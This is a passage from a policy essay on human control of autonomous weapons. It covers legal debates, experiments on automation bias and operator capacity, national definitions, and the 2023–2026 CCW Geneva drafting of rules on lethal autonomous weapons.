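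Human Rights Watch replied that robots would lack compassion too. A soldier might hold fire when a child points a gun, even if the law allows a shot, and troops sometimes refuse to fire on their own people. The organisation also feared that leaders would go to war more readily if machines did the fighting. If a robot killed civilians unlawfully, it might be unfair to blame the commander, programmer or manufacturer for an act none of them had foreseen, and punishing the robot would be pointless.

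These arguments are strongest for weapons that attack people in places where civilians live. They are much weaker for a weapon that attacks radars or warships far from any town, yet the proposed ban would cover both kinds of weapon if nobody supervised the attack.

### Schmitt and Thurnher's reply

Schmitt and Thurnher accused Human Rights Watch of confusing an unlawful weapon with an unlawful use of a weapon. Biological weapons are unlawful even against soldiers, while a rifle is a lawful weapon that can be used unlawfully, for example to shoot a prisoner. Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 were too inaccurate to use lawfully against targets in cities, but Iraq could have fired them at troops in open desert.

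By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise a civilian could still lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert. It would need limits on where it could go and probably on how long it could operate. A weapon designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell fighters from civilians.

This is a good answer to the claim that existing law already rules out every fully autonomous weapon, but a weaker one to the call for a treaty, since governments can agree to ban a lawful weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the 1995 ban on permanently blinding lasers, which governments agreed to before anyone had fielded such lasers. They considered it a poor precedent because armies lost little by giving those lasers up.

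On proportionality, the lawyers accepted that machines were unlikely to judge military advantage well soon. They proposed that people make the judgment beforehand. For example, a commander might allow a weapon to attack a tank if it estimated that the attack would kill no more than one civilian. Schmitt and Thurnher thought this limit would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The weapon would only have to estimate the number of civilians at risk.

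A limit set in advance can go out of date. Destroying a tank that is about to attack may justify a risk that destroying the same tank in retreat would not. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after it was last programmed. They hoped commanders could adjust the limits by radio, but an autonomous weapon is most useful where an enemy has jammed the radio.

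Schmitt and Thurnher also pointed out that people make mistakes that machines might avoid. The Vincennes's computers had correctly shown the Iranian airliner climbing. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. Commanders must choose the available weapon that endangers civilians least, if it does the job equally well at no significant extra risk to their own forces. If that weapon were autonomous, a ban would put civilians in more danger. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Schmitt and Thurnher had comparable evidence about autonomous weapons, which Schmitt and Thurnher believed had not gone beyond the design stage.

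The lawyers thought existing law could also deal with accountability. Anyone who programs a weapon to commit a war crime is responsible for the crime, and so is an operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded area. Human Rights Watch had already accepted that a reckless commander could be liable. The disagreement is mainly about accidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A human in the loop does not guarantee accountability for those either, as the finding of no negligence on the Vincennes shows.

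Schmitt and Thurnher concluded that humans are "never really" out of the loop, because people decide when and where to use a weapon and what limits to program into it. Earlier in the article, they quoted the Board's statement that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". Both claims are true of the whole process of building and launching a weapon, but Human Rights Watch was asking who decides at the moment of attack.

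## Whether a supervisor can step in: experiments on human oversight of automation

A human on the loop can prevent a wrongful attack only by noticing that something is wrong, working out what it is and pressing the abort button before the weapon fires. The simplest obstacle is lack of time, as with the operator who had 12 seconds and needed 15. A supervisor with plenty of time can still fail by losing track of what the machine is doing, by no longer paying attention after hours of watching it work correctly, or by believing a wrong answer on the screen. Supervising several weapons at once makes all of this harder. Researchers have tested these problems separately, more often on students and pilots than on weapon crews.

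### Taking over from a machine

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had time to save their aircraft, but they did not understand what was happening. In 2009 ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot, which could not work without them, returned control to the crew. The anthropologist Elish (2019) describes what followed in *Moral Crumple Zones*. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning that they no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, and more than a minute later the aircraft was still high enough for this to work, at over 30,000 feet. It hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring the systems than flying by hand.

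*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), by Endsley and Kiris, reports a laboratory experiment in which an expert system, a program that gives specialised advice, helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions without the program. They stayed more aware of the situation when the automation left them more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss of awareness was the shift from actively solving a problem to passively following the program's work. A delay that does no harm in navigation could matter for a weapon's supervisor, who may have only seconds to step in.

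Thirty university students took part in a related experiment that Kaber and Endsley (1997) reported in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. The students had to eliminate as many coloured boxes as they could before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. They worked at one of ten levels of automation, from none to full. In some of the ten-minute trials the automation failed three times, leaving the student to work by hand for a minute. In others the experimenters froze the screen and asked the student what was happening in the task.

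The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the choices and the computer helped carry them out. They did worse when the computer also helped devise the strategy, but they overlooked the most boxes when they worked entirely by hand. These results give some support for letting a person choose the target and a machine aim the weapon, though boxes on a screen are much simpler than aircraft on a radar. Trained crews may also react differently than students. The nuclear plant operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment became more aware of the situation as automation increased.

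### Watching a machine that is usually right

Kaber and Endsley distinguish lost awareness from fading vigilance, which occurs during long periods of monitoring, and from complacency, which develops when a machine is so reliable that people stop expecting it to fail. Automation can also make monitoring harder, because operators have less to do but often more to watch. Kaber and Endsley give the example of an airliner that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. They relied on an automatic warning, which did not work, instead of checking for themselves.

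A less attentive supervisor does not necessarily make a reliable machine more dangerous than an unreliable one. The numbers here are invented:

| | Errors per 1,000 targets | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable machine | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Reliable machine in familiar conditions | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Reliable machine in unfamiliar conditions | 100 | 50% | 50 |

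The reliable machine is safer in familiar conditions, even though its supervisor misses half the errors. A brittle system becomes dangerous in unfamiliar conditions, because errors become common while the supervisor is still used to trusting it.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, as at Detroit. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation.

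While planning the controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, Cummings found a potential for automation bias in a test of a rough prototype of a decision aid. Cummings considered it just as important that the analysis had identified tasks the Navy should not automate. Redirecting a missile is similar to supervising a weapon, but a prototype test is weak evidence of how often trained crews would make mistakes.

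*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds without a time limit, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

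People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. After AI advice, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that it was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They explain that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and a poorer view. After AI advice, the increase was about 3.5 percentage points.

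These rates measure reliance on advice that was sometimes correct. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so taking advice was not obviously a mistake.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure mistakes, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see that the advice was wrong.

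| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, although with only 20 such mistakes their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 12.1%. The 45% in the fourth row is easy to misread. Kahn and colleagues call it "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice. But they count people as following advice only if they switched, so someone who was right from the start and kept the same answer seems to count as rejecting it. The number of rounds supports this reading. If 44% of the cadets' easier rounds came with AI advice, as in the experiment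 as a whole, the total would be

236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519

That is almost exactly the 516 in the table, so the total appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

If so, the last row understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because there were only two possible answers and a person who was already wrong could not switch to the AI's wrong answer. If people's first answers were right as often as they were during practice, wrong advice led members of the public to abandon a correct answer about 35% of the time (18.2 ÷ 0.52) and cadets about 11% of the time (8.3 ÷ 0.77). These estimates are rough because practice was untimed.

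Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment cannot prove it because the researchers did not test the same cadets before and after training. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. Cadets also paid more attention than the public to the quality of the source. They switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to how often the public switched.

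Both experiments tested something closer to a human in the loop than a human on the loop. Participants had to give an answer about every aircraft, so nobody had to notice a problem unprompted, and the researchers could not measure errors of omission. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random and only labelled it as coming from an "AI". A real system would be right far more often, which could make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

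### How many weapons one person can watch

Researchers who study teams of people and robots have a formula for the number of machines one person can handle. Olsen and Wood call this number "fan-out" in their paper *Fan-out*. It depends on neglect time and interaction time, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Neglect time is how long, on average, a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the robot back to its best performance.

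fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With 60 seconds of neglect time and 10 of interaction time, the fan-out is

60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7

The operator spends 10 seconds on one robot, then has 60 seconds to attend to six others before the first needs help again. Seven robots is an upper limit, and it applies to identical robots that work independently. The limit is lower when the robots have to perform better, because the operator must return to each one sooner. Cluttered surroundings also shorten the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention.

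Seven robots would keep this operator busy for all 70 seconds of every cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance worsened significantly when people were busy more than 70% of the time. Five robots would take up 50 of the 70 seconds, or 71%, so four would be safer.

The original formula also ignores waiting. A robot may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time:

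fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A wait of 10 seconds would reduce the fan-out in the example from seven to four. Cummings and Mitchell applied the new formula to a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. The operator changed the drones' plans when something unexpected happened and sometimes armed and fired their weapons by hand. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of delays before operators realised a drone needed attention. Under "management by exception", which is much like having a human on the loop, the computer acts unless the operator objects. The cut was still 36% under that arrangement.

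A more recent study, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), found that the two most common models overestimated how many robots people could manage. It distinguishes between how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can. The worse the operator's estimate of the robots' abilities, the further the team falls short of its potential.

Fan-out describes average performance over many cycles, whereas a single missed deadline can be fatal with a weapon. Suppose a defence system selects 20 targets in two minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to review each one:

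120 ÷ 20 = 6 reviewed

20 − 6 = 14 unreviewed

With a human in the loop, the system would not fire at those 14. With a human on the loop, it would fire at all of them without a review. If two of the 20 targets were friendly aircraft and the operator chose at random which ones to review, the chance of reviewing neither would be

14/20 × 13/19 ≈ 0.48

Reviewing all 20 would take 400 seconds of work, so the unit would need four operators. Alternatively, software could put the most doubtful targets first, but this works only if the software can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

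### How to restore control

People who approve every shot make mistakes too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised fire, but it hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

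Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have prevented this. But Ramos opposes letting a machine decide to kill in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons might work at high altitude or on the open sea because those settings are less ambiguous. One officer's experience cannot establish whether people or machines make more mistakes, but in this case human approval clearly failed because the information behind it was wrong.

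Better training is one remedy, as the Patriot reviews had recommended. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls for qualification standards to ensure that users understand what a system can and cannot do. But CSET also found that the design of the controls contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

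On Flight 447, the controls misled the pilots. When the nose was too high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose brought the reading back into range and set off the warning again, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem. The pilots also could not feel through their control sticks what each other was doing.

A good design can keep the operator involved, as when the twelve pilots in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* kept control of weapon release. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the best designs encourage people to check a machine's advice independently. But checking takes time. If it raised the review time in the saturation example from 20 seconds to 30, the operator would get through only four of the 20 targets.

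Other measures do not depend on the supervisor noticing anything. Before switching a weapon on, a commander can restrict it to an area without civilian traffic, make it stop after an hour or limit how often it fires. A weapon that could fire only once every 20 seconds would never outpace the operator in the example, but it would stop at most six of 20 incoming missiles. Prior authorisation gives people more time to think, but it can go out of date, as can the limits that Schmitt and Thurnher proposed.

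### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who could not have prevented a failure may still have to answer for it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

Elish gives the example of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Newspaper headlines nevertheless blamed human error. After the crash of Flight 447, American reports also focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known that the airspeed sensors could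 ice up and had begun replacing them.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Elish argues that operators receive more blame than their control over the system justifies, not that they are blameless. The pilots of Flight 447 did stall the aircraft, and the Uber driver may have been watching a video. Under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure. A weapon's manufacturer could similarly argue that the weapon worked as designed because its operator had a few seconds to abort.

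The argument is based on a few well-known accidents and concerns public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

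This suggests that operators are most open to blame when they appear to have had a chance to intervene. An abort button creates that appearance even if there is too little time to use it. The Army board that recommended a reprimand after the second Patriot shootdown based its recommendation on such an apparent chance.

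## How other governments define human control of weapons

Most governments define an autonomous weapon, promise not to build one, and separately describe the role they expect people to play in using other weapons. Few classify weapons by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. A promise not to build autonomous weapons covers only those that meet the government's definition. US Directive 3000.09 classifies some existing weapons as autonomous and permits them, subject to review, while several other governments define autonomous weapons as machines far more advanced than any in service and renounce them.

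### The United Kingdom

In March 2011, sixteen months before the Board's report, the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note called *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The note used "autonomous" only for a system that could understand "higher level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action. A system that followed preset rules was "automated", even without human supervision. The radar-hunting drone Harpy would therefore count as automated under the British definition, although it would count as autonomous under the American one.

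"The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems", a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, describes the human in the loop as a legal requirement that was eroding. According to the note, an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on the evidence of its own sensors, provided that its software could apply the laws of war.

The ministry kept the definition in the doctrine that replaced the note in 2017. By then Britain was also stating that it had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop any, and would always keep its weapons under human control. Because the ministry defined autonomy as human-like understanding, Britain could make this promise and still buy almost any weapon that engineers know how to build. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition differed from those of other governments and asked the ministry to change it, but the ministry declined.

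The June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, is more useful because it applies to any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in such weapons and opposes any that lack it. A human can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. The ministry argued that real-time supervision might unnecessarily constrain, for example, a ship's defences against very fast missiles. British policy therefore allows a human to be out of the loop when the weapon fires if someone has set suitable limits, but it does not define which limits are suitable.

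In November 2024 the ministry issued binding internal rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, to put its 2022 principles into practice. These rules mostly concern procedure, such as who is responsible for an AI project and how its staff assess ethical risks. They do not change the 2022 standard for weapons.

### France and Germany

France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, distinguished between two kinds of weapon in April 2021. A fully autonomous lethal weapon can change its own operating rules beyond the limits people set for it and attack without a military commander assessing the situation. The committee advised France to renounce these. A partially autonomous lethal weapon can also identify and attack targets by itself, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and set limits on where, when and under what conditions it may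 do so. The committee considered such weapons acceptable with safeguards.

The French boundary between partially and fully autonomous weapons does not match any of the boundaries between humans in, on and out of the loop. If a commander sends a weapon to hunt radars in one valley for an hour and nobody can contact it in that time, a human is out of the loop, but France would class the weapon as only partially autonomous. Under Directive 3000.09, it would be autonomous and might need a senior review.

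Germany once set the threshold even higher. In Geneva in April 2018, its diplomats said that an autonomous weapon must be able to learn and develop self-awareness. No weapon is known to be self-aware, so rules based on this definition would have covered no known weapon. The coalition government formed in 2021 rejected lethal weapons that are completely beyond human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. Germany and France have since argued for a two-tier approach that would ban weapons operating entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons.

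### The Dutch "wider loop"

Unusually, the Netherlands has based its policy on the idea of a loop. In October 2015 two official advisory bodies, one on international affairs and the other on international law, published a joint report on autonomous weapons. They distinguished the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target from a "wider loop" that also includes planning the attack. In the wider loop, people choose the weapon, decide what it may attack, estimate the danger to civilians and order the weapon's use. The advisers thought that people could exercise meaningful control at these stages even if nobody could intervene afterwards. The Dutch government accepted this view in 2016.

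Suppose planners send a weapon to attack air defence radars in a 20-kilometre square between two and four in the morning. They know the area and have checked that no civilian radar there emits a similar signal. At ten past three the weapon finds a radar and destroys it. No human was in the loop when it fired, but the planners were in the wider loop because they had chosen the type of target, the area and the time.

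The idea of the wider loop realistically describes how armed forces control many long-range weapons, and it places decisions at the stage when people have time to make them. But almost every weapon, including a mine, has someone in its wider loop. The idea therefore has the same weakness as the Board's remark that people supervise every system "at some level", unless it sets a minimum for what planners must know and how long that knowledge must stay accurate. The Dutch advisers partly recognised this by tying the wider loop to "meaningful" control, and their second report, in December 2021, put more weight on international regulation.

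The 2015 Dutch definition also counted a weapon as autonomous only if a person could not stop the attack after launch. This excluded weapons with a human on the loop. China used a similar condition in 2018, alongside several others.

### China's five conditions

China submitted its definition to the Geneva talks in a working paper of April 2018. It listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

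1. The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes in or controls any part of the task.
3. Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

A weapon has to meet all five, and China added that the list might not be complete, so there could be further conditions. The third rules out any weapon with a human on the loop, because the supervisor can stop it. Three familiar weapons show how little is left:

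| Condition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy in autonomous mode | Simple contact mine at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | No, someone is watching | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to stop | No | Only if the crew cannot recall it | Yes |
| Attacks regardless of target | No | No, it looks for certain radar signals | Yes |
| Learns and exceeds expectations | No | No | No |
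| **Autonomous under China's definition** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

The mine comes closest to meeting China's definition and falls outside it only because it cannot learn. A more advanced weapon could fall outside the definition more easily than a crude one, because better sensors would let it choose among targets and a radio link would let someone call it off. An abort button is therefore enough to exempt a weapon, a loophole that Gubrud had praised the Pentagon for closing. China did not explain how to classify a weapon whose abort button stops working when an enemy jams the link.

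The fourth condition narrows the definition further. A weapon that kills regardless of target is indiscriminate, and the laws of war already prohibit it. China said at the talks that same month that it favoured a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. By this definition, the ban would cover only weapons that no army could lawfully use.

In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have the five characteristics, and "acceptable" ones, which people always control and can suspend at any time. A radar-hunting weapon that does not learn and that nobody can recall fits neither group, because it has only three of the five characteristics and people cannot suspend it. Most weapons with a human out of the loop would also fit neither group, and China has not said what should happen to them.

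### Russia, Israel, India, South Korea and NATO

In a 2019 working paper, Russia defined lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned equipment, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat or support missions without an operator. Ordnance includes missiles and bombs, and Russia could plausibly count Harpy as ordnance too. Russia accepts that people should control weapons but argues that each state should decide how, and it opposes a treaty.

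In September 2026, during the last week of expert talks, the Israeli delegate said that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to switch it on, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The delegate said none of this requires "continuous human supervision". Israel's position is close to the Pentagon's in that neither specifies where in the loop a person must be.

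India has published less about weapons in particular. It was one of four states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and it has argued that a binding treaty would be premature. In October 2024 its defence ministry issued a framework for trustworthy military AI. The framework includes principles such as reliability and transparency but does not specify who must approve an attack.

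In 2023 South Korea joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan in proposing draft rules based on existing law. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and states would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons and where and for how long they operate. South Korea also hosted a summit on military AI in September 2024, where about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding document that called for "appropriate human involvement".

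NATO adopted principles for AI in October 2021 but has no binding definition of an autonomous weapon. Under one of the principles, people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This resembles a human on the loop, but NATO set no minimum time for the person to act. Its members would have had trouble agreeing on more, since they include the United States, France and the Netherlands.

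### From where the person sits to what the person knows

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, proposed "meaningful human control" as a standard in 2013, in response to British policy. It began from two cases it expected most people to reject. In the first, a machine uses force with no human control. In the second, a person presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the target. The person in the second case is in the loop, so having a person in the loop is not enough to make human control meaningful.

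Article 36 later set out what it thought control requires:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and open to inspection.
- The user has accurate information about the intended result, the weapon and the surroundings.
- People make their judgments in good time and can intervene in good time.
- Someone is accountable for what happens.

The operator in the twelve-second example who presses the approve button without finishing the checks is in the loop but fails the second requirement. The captain of the Vincennes also failed it because he acted on a false altitude. A commander who switches on an anti-ship weapon for half an hour, in waters where reliable surveillance shows only enemy warships, might come closer to meeting the requirement despite being out of the loop.

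In its comments on a negotiating draft, Article 36 (2024) emphasised that a person who activates an autonomous weapon gives it only a "target profile", a general description of what to attack. The weapon may then strike without the person having chosen or known the specific target, time or place.

Neither the phrase nor the list specifies how much information is enough. Artillery crews have often fired at places they could not see, relying on someone else's report, and few people would say they had no control over their guns. Governments that want few limits can therefore accept the phrase, or something like it, and argue later about what it means. The same happens with "appropriate levels of human judgment". Campaigners can at least use the list to question a particular weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats the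 content of the standard as more important than its name.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have argued about these standards mainly in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols on particular weapons, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They began informal discussions of autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts, made up of government delegations, which first met in 2017.

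In 2023 they gave the group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This meant the group could draft rules without agreeing whether they would be binding. It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, whose diplomat Robert in den Bosch chaired the group. Members wanted a report by the end of 2026, and preferably a year earlier.

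The chair revised a draft, called the "rolling text", after each round. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December 2025, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target, so this definition would include Harpy, while China's would not.

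This version requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of such weapons within the law. States should ensure it through five measures:

1. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
2. The people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
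3. The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.
4. People can deactivate it in time, or it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
5. It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

None of the measures requires a person to approve an attack or watch the weapon. A timer would satisfy the fourth measure in place of a supervisor. Humans may therefore be out of the loop, as long as people have restricted the weapon enough beforehand to know roughly what it will do.

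Limits on the number of attacks show how this can work. Imagine a weapon that picks the wrong target once in every 20 attacks. If its commander allows it 20 attacks before it must stop, the average number of mistakes is

20 × 1/20 = 1

If the weapon can make 200 attacks before anyone looks at the results, the average is 10. Limiting the number of attacks doesn't make the weapon more accurate, but it gives people a chance to notice the problem sooner. A later draft left out the number of attacks, and in September 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored.

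The December 2025 version of the definition omits a sentence from the July 2024 draft that counted weapons as autonomous if they needed only nominal human input after activation. Article 36 had supported the sentence because, without it, a manufacturer could require a meaningless tap on a screen and describe the weapon as not autonomous.

### What the drafts lost

The standard for human control weakened during drafting. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* says a November 2024 draft included a ban on using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the group's draft still required human judgement and control, but no longer prohibited a weapon solely for lacking them. Human Rights Watch asked the group in January 2026 to make the prohibition explicit.

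The chair also moved the standard from the draft's section on existing law to the rules specific to autonomous weapons, a change the chair explains in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Article 36 (2025) had considered the link between human control and compliance with international law "central to the whole 'rolling text'". The move matters because if existing law already requires human control, every state must provide it today, whereas a state that rejects the new instrument could ignore a new rule.

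The requirement for predictability was even less settled. An earlier draft had called for the effects of a weapon to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for it, but the group had deleted these words by December 2025. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that a similar requirement had returned by July 2026, along with a requirement for testing in realistic and variable conditions.

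The ICRC thought the July draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. The other, which earlier drafts had included, was to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would have dealt directly with the problem of orders going out of date. A civilian bus carrying troops is a lawful target only while it carries them, and by the time a weapon sent to attack the bus finds it an hour later, the bus may be full of civilians. A warship is much less likely to change its status while the weapon is on its way.

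### "Control and human judgment"

During the final week, 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgment.

Israel welcomed the new wording because the old phrase might suggest that people had to control a weapon continuously. Britain also welcomed it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the words that followed made clear that humans would exercise control. Canada also preferred the old wording, and thought that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that the word "indirectly" would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

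Singapore addressed supervision most directly, in its reply to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". It said this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully, and that constant human control contradicted the idea of autonomy.

Singapore is right about a single engagement, as the twelve-second example shows. But an air defence system may operate for days, and a crew with no time to veto the first shot can still switch the system off before the tenth if the first hits a friendly aircraft. A rule could require control over the whole operation without requiring a veto over every shot, and the delegates' phrases did not clearly separate these two requirements.

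The ICRC took a middle position. It told the United Nations meeting that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, by being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but do not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Like the Dutch idea of a wider loop, this position counts planning as control, but only if the planners can foresee what the weapon will do.

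The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United States and Russia had pushed for large changes on the last day, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised by 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The deletions included the requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably and that states consider ethics. Each of the two countries had about ten lawyers working on the text in a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises the same investigation, leads with another deletion, the requirement for humans to review targets that AI has selected.

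That last deletion is the most relevant here because human review of a target before a strike is nearly the definition of a human in the loop. The text had included such review until the final day.

The agreed definition is nevertheless broad. It covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, the parts need only operate together. In a network where any of several sensors may find the target and any of several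 launchers may fire, it may be impossible to tell in advance which parts make up the weapon. Sari suggests that equipment nobody thinks of as a weapon might then need a legal review.

The word "capable" also makes the definition depend on what the machine can do rather than how people are using it, so Phalanx seems to be covered even when its crew has chosen manual mode. The agreed wording omits China's condition that nobody can stop the weapon, although China could have blocked the report.

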